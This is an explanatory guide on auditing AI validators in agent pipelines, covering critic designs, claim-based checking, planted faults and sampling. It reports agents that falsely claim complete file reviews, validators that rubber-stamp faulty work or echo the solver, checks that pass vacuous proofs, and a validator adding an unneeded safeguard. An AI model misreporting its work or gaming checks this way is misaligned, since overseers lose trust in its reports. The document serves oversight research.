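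Two of the critic designs gave the critic only the task and the agent's file changes. The other two added the full trajectory, meaning the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. On Terminal-Bench, the designs with the trajectory did better, gaining 8.4 and 9.5 points, while those without it gained 5.9 and 6.9. Results on SWE-bench Verified were mixed, with gains of 6.1 and 3.9 points with the trajectory and 5.1 and 6.6 without it. On 18 visual and interactive tasks, where people compared the finished products, the critics without the trajectory did better. Including the trajectory also made the critic 29–43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks, so Zhang and colleagues recommend giving it only the task and the changes by default.

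With so few tasks, differences of two or three points between designs could easily be due to chance. The results give no sign that reading the agent's reasoning made these critics much more likely to approve bad work. That may be because they had to test the agent's claims by running the code.

The same critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, checked all seven agents and was cheaper per token than most of them. This seems to conflict with the Hard2Verify finding that a weaker validator misses most of a strong solver's errors. The results probably differ because a critic that runs a program gets evidence that doesn't depend on how well it can follow the solver's argument. The harness study also measured how often agents finished their tasks after feedback, not how many faults the critic caught.

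More review improved accuracy slightly. On Terminal-Bench, one critic with one round of review gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt. Four successive rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77, and four critics reviewing the same version gave 65.8% at $0.62. Using four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent revised its work only once, after receiving all their findings.

### Breaking the work into claims

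The critics in the harness study decided for themselves what to test. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, make the system write down what it has to check before it checks anything. An ordinary program coordinates six model roles and computes the verdict from their findings:

1. An extractor turns the solver's record into a graph of claims and shows which claims depend on which. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence the choice of claims.
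2. A compiler lists the checks that each claim has to pass. For the final result, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting files, so the solver can't replace the task with an easier one.
3. A critic looks for holes in the list, such as a case that would pass every check and still make the claim false. It also looks for checks that a correct solution would fail.
4. An "oracle" proposes a way to carry out each check, an executor runs it, and a "judger" reviews the evidence.

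The system labels the final result as verified, supported by weaker evidence, partly checked, unverified or refuted. It never counts a crashed check in the solver's favor, and it refutes a claim only on conclusive evidence, such as a counterexample.

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Only 36 tasks had both passing and failing attempts. The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of them, and a method in which the same model scored the written records did so on 24. The comparison somewhat favors the new system because a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first place had passed, and ties are more likely with five verdict levels than with fine-grained scores.

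They then attached the system to a working agent, which received any refutations and counterexamples before it finished.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the system | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level math) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On 39 tasks, one version of the agent succeeded and the other failed. The version with the system solved 30 of these, and the version without it solved 9. Each version tried each task only once, but a split this uneven is unlikely to be luck. On one FrontierMath problem, both versions first reached the same wrong value, which differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical comparison to detect. The system refuted the wrong value by analysis, and the agent corrected its answer.

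It is less clear that the claims and evidence produced the gain. The system made the agent take about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an agent given the same extra computation. On two of the benchmarks, the harness also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a completed certificate. Zhang and colleagues found that sending an agent back can raise accuracy even without evidence of a fault.

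The time needed for checking limits where an operator can use the method. Checking one recorded attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three minutes and cost $0.02.

The system also chose badly in six tasks. In two, it verified a failing attempt because its checks treated the solver's own output as the standard. In two others, it refuted the only passing attempt because it read an instruction too literally. For example, one task named three Python packages, and the system rejected a correct program for also importing the standard module "sys". In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. A stronger model corrected some errors in handling evidence, but it still treated solver output as the standard in one case and rejected the program that imported "sys".

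For Trace B, the extractor would probably list "there are 34 multiples of 3" as a claim, and the executor could refute it with a short program. The trace could still pass, because its final answer, 67, is correct and the verdict on that answer depends only on the checks derived from the task. If other agents will reuse the steps, the operator should also reject traces with refuted intermediate claims.

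### Where a program should replace the model's judgment

If a program can settle a claim, a model doesn't need to judge it. Programs can count, recompute a sum or confirm that a quoted sentence appears in a document. *SymStep* (2026) describes a system that applies a symbolic checker to each reasoning step, instead of translating the whole problem into logic. Its tests covered 84 problems, such as grid puzzles, scheduling and arithmetic, so they don't show how far the method extends to less structured reasoning.

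A proof checker goes further by confirming that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions in every case. Its result is only as useful as the statement it proves, and a person or model has to write that statement.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny programmer can add an "ensures" clause to say what must be true of a program's result. Without one, the checker still confirms other properties, such as termination, but it proves nothing general about the result.

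Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. On a set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no "ensures" clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a specification. The prompt's worked example had no such clause either, so the model was following the pattern it was given. Although 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests, the 99.1% acceptance rate should not be treated as evidence that the programs were correct.

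The 1.9% figure is also easy to misread. As Vempaty and colleagues point out, a clause can state a meaningful requirement without referring to a separate definition, and a clause that does refer to one can be trivial. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

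Their own system requires every proof to refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Incomplete specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in translating the programs from Dafny to Rust.

The same thing can happen with Trace B. A proof checker would accept the true equation "50 + 34 − 17 = 67" and a proof that 67 numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, but neither tests the false step. To test that step, the operator has to give the checker the claim that exactly 34 numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3, which the checker can't prove.

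An operator can test a specification by trying it on answers known to be wrong. A specification that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 programs that Dafny had verified and that had passed their hidden tests, and applied a group of checks that included this kind of test. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check.

### An instruction for Trace B

The instruction below is for a validator that can run code. It draws on the designs above, but no experiment has tested this wording, so an operator should try it on labelled traces first.

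> You will receive a problem and a numbered solution that may contain no false steps, one, or several. A correct final answer does not show that the steps are correct. Restate what each step claims about the problem, in a sentence that makes sense without the rest of the solution. Check each claim by a different method from the one in the solution. For a count or a calculation, run a short program based on the wording of the problem. Label every step "true", "false", "unsupported" or "unchecked", even after you find a false one. Use "false" only if you can give a calculation or an example that contradicts the claim, "unsupported" if the solution leaves out a case or an argument that the step needs, and "unchecked" if you could not complete the check. If a step relies on an earlier false result, name that result and say whether the step adds a new error. For each step, return its number, the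 restated claim, your evidence and the label. Do not give an overall verdict.

A validator that follows this instruction on Trace B should produce something like this:

| Step | Restated claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 | The program counts 50 | True |
| 2 | 34 numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 | The program counts 33, and 34 × 3 = 102 | False |
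| 3 | 17 numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 | The program counts 16, and 17 × 6 = 102 | False |
| 4 | The number divisible by 2 or 3 is 50 + 34 − 17 = 67 | The total is right, but it relies on the false counts in steps 2 and 3 | Unsupported, no new error |

The opening lines tell the validator that there may be no errors, since asking it to find the first error may encourage false alarms. They also warn it not to rely on the answer. Such a warning was not enough in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, so the operator should also leave out reference answers and other reviewers' verdicts.

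Restating each claim matters because step 2 is partly true. 100/3 does round up to 34, but 34 is not the number of multiples. A validator that checks only the rounding will approve the step.

The second instruction keeps the validator from repeating the solver's mistake, because a program that tests each number from 1 to 100 doesn't round anything.

The labels are meant to limit false alarms without turning doubt into approval. Requiring evidence for a "false" label should discourage vague objections, which add up over a long trace. "Unsupported" applies to steps with the kind of gap that Seed-OSS-36B approved in olympiad proofs. "Unchecked" keeps a failed program run from counting as a pass.

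The fourth instruction separates new errors from inherited ones. The addition in step 4 is correct, so the solver needs to fix the two counts that go into it.

The validator has to continue past the first false step because a partial correction would make this correct answer wrong. If it reported only the 34, the solver might change that number to 33 and compute 50 + 33 − 17 = 66.

The last line leaves the decision to the program that runs the pipeline. The program can reject any trace with a false or unsupported step, return the evidence to the solver, and send unchecked steps to a person or a stronger validator.

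## Auditing a validator inside a working pipeline

The approval rate, the share of the solver's work that the validator accepts, is the easiest number to monitor in a working pipeline. It is a poor measure of the validator because it also depends on how good the solver is. In all three pipelines below, the validator approves about 90% of the solver's work.

| Solver's work that is correct | Correct work accepted | Faulty work caught | Faulty share of accepted work |
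|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 96% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 95% | 15% | 47% |

Changes in the approval rate aren't much more informative. By the acceptance formula, a drop in the middle-row solver's accuracy from 90% to 70% would have lowered the approval rate only from 93.9% to 89.7%. An operator could easily mistake that for ordinary variation.

To measure the validator's catch rate, the operator needs to know from a source other than the validator which items are faulty. The operator can plant known faults, have people grade a sample, or track how approved work turns out.

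### Planting known faults

The operator plants faults in correct work and sends it through the same queue as ordinary work. The validator should not be able to recognize a test item, and the program must remove the item after the verdict so that no user or agent receives it. The operator should also send some unaltered items through the same way to measure false alarms.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, describe a good way to check a planted fault before using it. They recorded every file and line that a reader would need to find the fault. They then confirmed that a model given only those files reported the fault, that the model didn't report it after they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. Without such checks, a miss might only mean the fault was impossible to find.

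Small tests can't prove that a validator is good. If it catches all n planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A validator that catches 30 out of 30 could therefore still miss one fault in ten. Validators also often catch planted faults more easily than real ones, so a good result is likely to overstate the validator's performance and is weaker evidence than a bad one.

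Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) got a very bad result in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* In their system, agents change router settings, and a validator reads a dossier of router output to decide whether the change worked across the network. The researchers made four altered copies of each of six sound dossiers. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, another had output from a command the task didn't call for, a third had an observation that a later one contradicted, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output.

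Two validators, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times, in random order and without labels. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A simple rule-based checker also accepted the six sound dossiers but rejected all 24 altered ones.

The researchers wrote the checker for those four defects, so its perfect score shows that the defects were visible in the dossiers but not that it would catch any others. The altered dossiers also came from only six network changes. All six changes had succeeded, so the fault was in the evidence rather than the outcome, much as in Trace B. Even so, once an audit finds a fault that a rule can describe, the operator should add the rule to the program and stop relying on the validator to notice it.

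### TeamBench

If a script can grade the work, an operator can check every one of the validator's verdicts. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for teams of three agents. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote and ran the code, and a validator decided whether the result passed. Each agent worked in a separate container, so the validator couldn't fix the code itself.

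The researchers tried all 27 ways of assigning Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles. Each team attempted 25 tasks three times, for 2,025 runs in total, and each model was the validator in 675 of them. A submission passed only if it met every check in the grading script. In 1,083 runs the validator recorded a verdict, with these results:

| Validator | Verdicts recorded | Failing work accepted | Passing work rejected |
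|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
| All | 1,083 | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

The faulty share of approved work also depends on how often the executor fails. If 30% of the work is faulty, that share is

(0.30 × 0.494) / (0.30 × 0.494 + 0.70 × 0.934) = 0.148 / 0.802 = 18.5%

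In the experiment itself, 72% of the submissions with a verdict were failing, and so were 57% of the accepted ones.

The pooled 49.4% also depends on how often each validator returned a verdict. GPT-5.4 Mini, the best of the three, did so in 82% of its runs and Gemini in 29%, so GPT-5.4 Mini has more weight in the pooled rate. The unweighted average of the three rates is 57.8%.

The other 942 runs have no verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or validator turns that never finished. Kim and colleagues include them in a second false acceptance rate of 22.3%, dividing the same 384 acceptances by 1,720 (the 778 failing submissions plus the 942 runs without a verdict). This treats every missing verdict as a correct rejection of failing work, although some of that work may have been fine and no validator had found anything wrong with it. The 22.3% describes a pipeline that blocks work without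 a verdict. A pipeline that let such work through would accept 1,326 of the 1,720, or 77%, again assuming that all of it was failing. Operators should therefore count missing verdicts separately and check whether their pipeline blocks or accepts work without a verdict.

The grading scripts may have wrongly failed some of the work that the validators accepted. On the tasks whose scripts passed an audit, the false acceptance rate was 38.7%, which is lower but still poor. The validators had the requirements, the files and the executor's own test logs but couldn't run code, so these rates are weak evidence about validators that can run tests. All three models were also small for 2026.

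The researchers read the 384 false acceptances and found that some validators, most often Haiku, had approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini, had repeated the executor's statement that the work was complete.

A validator can also do harm when it objects. In a separate experiment on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the validator raised the average score by 5.5 points. In one task, a bug in the web framework Django, the validator asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a working test while adding it. An audit should therefore include some work that the solver changed after an objection and compare the versions from before and after the change.

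### Grading a sample

Most pipelines have no script that can grade everything, so people have to grade a sample. The operator should sample accepted and rejected work separately, because a single random sample will contain few rejections.

Suppose a pipeline has accepted 9,000 items and rejected 1,000. People grade 300 of the accepted items and find 24 faulty (8%), which suggests that about 720 of the accepted items are faulty. They also grade 100 of the rejected items and find 40 faulty, which suggests that about 400 of the rejected items are faulty. The validator has therefore caught about 400 of 1,120 faulty items (36%) and rejected about 600 of 8,880 correct ones (7%). Grading only the accepted items would have shown that 8% were faulty, but not what share of all faulty items the validator had caught.

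The 8% has a margin of error of about ±3 points, which alone means the catch rate could be anywhere from 29% to 47%.

The graders must not see the validator's verdict. Kim and colleagues had three models judge 285 runs, once with the grading script's verdict in the prompt and once without it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement was 0.74 with the verdict and 0.07 without it, so the high agreement came mostly from the verdict they had all read. Removing the verdict also raised the share of runs that Gemini 3 Flash passed from 15% to 53%.

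Models are doubtful graders because they may share the validator's blind spots. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the instruction files that people write for coding agents. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. These files seem to be unusually hard to review, and the paper cites much higher figures for AI review of ordinary code.

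People can also approve work without checking it properly. In each of 17 TeamBench sessions, a person worked with two AI agents. The median session lasted three minutes, and the person declared the work complete in 16 of them. When a script regraded the submissions, only four passed fully. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because the regrading couldn't reproduce every test properly and the submissions met 79% of the checks on average. Still, an operator who pays people to grade a sample should include a few known faults to check the graders too.

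### Comparing verdicts with later outcomes

Some verdicts turn out to be wrong later, when a test fails, a user complains, or another agent can't use the result. To learn from these errors, the operator has to save the exact version the validator judged, because the solver may have changed it afterwards.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, show how to do this with agents that check their own work. They replayed each recorded run up to the first complete solution, graded that solution with the benchmark's official evaluator, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check. Across ten agents, 99.5% of the runs included a check, but the checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. When it reported none, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time.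 The averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct, which is partly why solutions that passed the agent's check were still so often wrong.

Unnoticed errors do more damage when later work depends on them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each of which built on the code left by the one before. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agents never saw the results. On average, the ten models finished 51% of the chains with all tests passing. After one unnoticed mistake, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often. Part of that increase arose because the requests that followed a mistake were harder. But the agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the original developers' code instead of the broken code.

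Cuadron and Gupta used the same ten models to test whether having another model review each request would solve the problem. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table gives results for five of them, in percent.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
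|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 8.6 |

Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart by the same author, and the last column shows how often the reviewer rejected the wrong one and accepted the correct one. GPT-6 Astra caught far more wrong code than the Claude models, but only because it rejected most code, whether it was correct or wrong.

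These were strong models that could run code, so the result is hard to reconcile with the harness study, in which critics raised agents' success rates by several points. The choice of errors probably explains much of the difference. Agents usually submit their work once their own tests pass, so the wrong implementations mostly contained mistakes that those tests had missed. The hidden tests may also have required behavior that the written request didn't make clear, although three models had audited every request to prevent this. A validator in a real pipeline also sees mostly errors that the solver couldn't find, so an audit should test it on those.

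The GPT models also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of those by other models. An operator with more than one solver should therefore calculate a separate catch rate for each solver.

An accurate outside check raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59% when the agent received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the code. For the two models that tried repeated repairs, one round that named the failing test worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. False alarms on one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, perhaps because a bare rejection, unlike the request in the Django task, doesn't push the agent toward a particular wrong change.

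Later outcomes can't replace the other two methods. Rejected work usually has no later outcome, and some accepted faults never cause visible trouble.

When approved work fails, the operator should read the whole run for earlier evidence against the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. If these annotations are right, adding a validator will often be less useful than a rule that forces the pipeline to address the warnings it already has.

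### Reviews that skip files

A validator can also approve work it never read. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers used each agent's tool-call log to work out which files it had opened. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

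In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews it said it had read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while those that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

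Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to helpers increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But when a review with helpers was still incomplete, the final report misled the user in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers built the five tasks to demand thorough reading and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates may not apply to shorter reviews. The method is easy to copy, though. A program can compare the validator's tool log with the list of files it was supposed to read, and reject an approval if any are missing. The program should check lines as well as files, because the model read every line in only 19.3% of runs.

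### Causes in the way the team is organized

An audit should also establish why the validator accepted a fault. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures in seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 21.3% of the failures concerned verification, and the rest the system's specification or problems between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) summarizes the three verification types as stopping before the task is finished, checking only part of the output or none of it, and checking the output but wrongly finding it correct.

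A program can prevent the pipeline from stopping early and require evidence that a check took place. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence.

Cemri and colleagues also argued that better models won't be enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compared these systems to organizations of capable people that fail because of flawed structure.

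Srinivasan and colleagues tested one such flaw, diffusion of responsibility, in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

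With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In the transcripts, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Agents in teams often treated the problem as outside their assigned part or left it to someone else.

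Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This was true whether the reviewers were extra agents, the other coders or the manager. A group chat partly helped some of the stronger models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file.

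This explanation is less certain outside the sepsis task. In a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and the agents' checking behavior consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic, and a Claude model labelled the transcripts. The experiment measured how teams balanced safety against cost, not whether they caught false steps. Still, an operator can easily check whether any agent is responsible for the final result rather than one part of it, and whether that agent can block or change the work.

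### Signs that should prompt an audit

An operator should audit the validator after any change to the solver, the validator, their instructions or the kind of task, even if nothing seems wrong. These signs also justify one:

- The validator has approved a long run of items without a rejection. If 5% of the work is faulty and the validator catches half of it, 200 approvals in a row have a probability of only 0.6%.
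- The approval rate stays the same after the tasks become harder or a weaker solver takes over.
- Approvals arrive faster than the validator could have read the work, or the tool log shows that it left files unopened.
- The validator's reasons are very short, or repeat the solver's own description of the work.
- More runs than usual end without a verdict, and the program lets their work through.
- The validator records an objection and then approves the work, with no change by the solver in between.
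- A later agent, a test or a user finds a serious fault in approved work. The operator should then grade other items that the validator approved around the same time, starting with those from the same solver.
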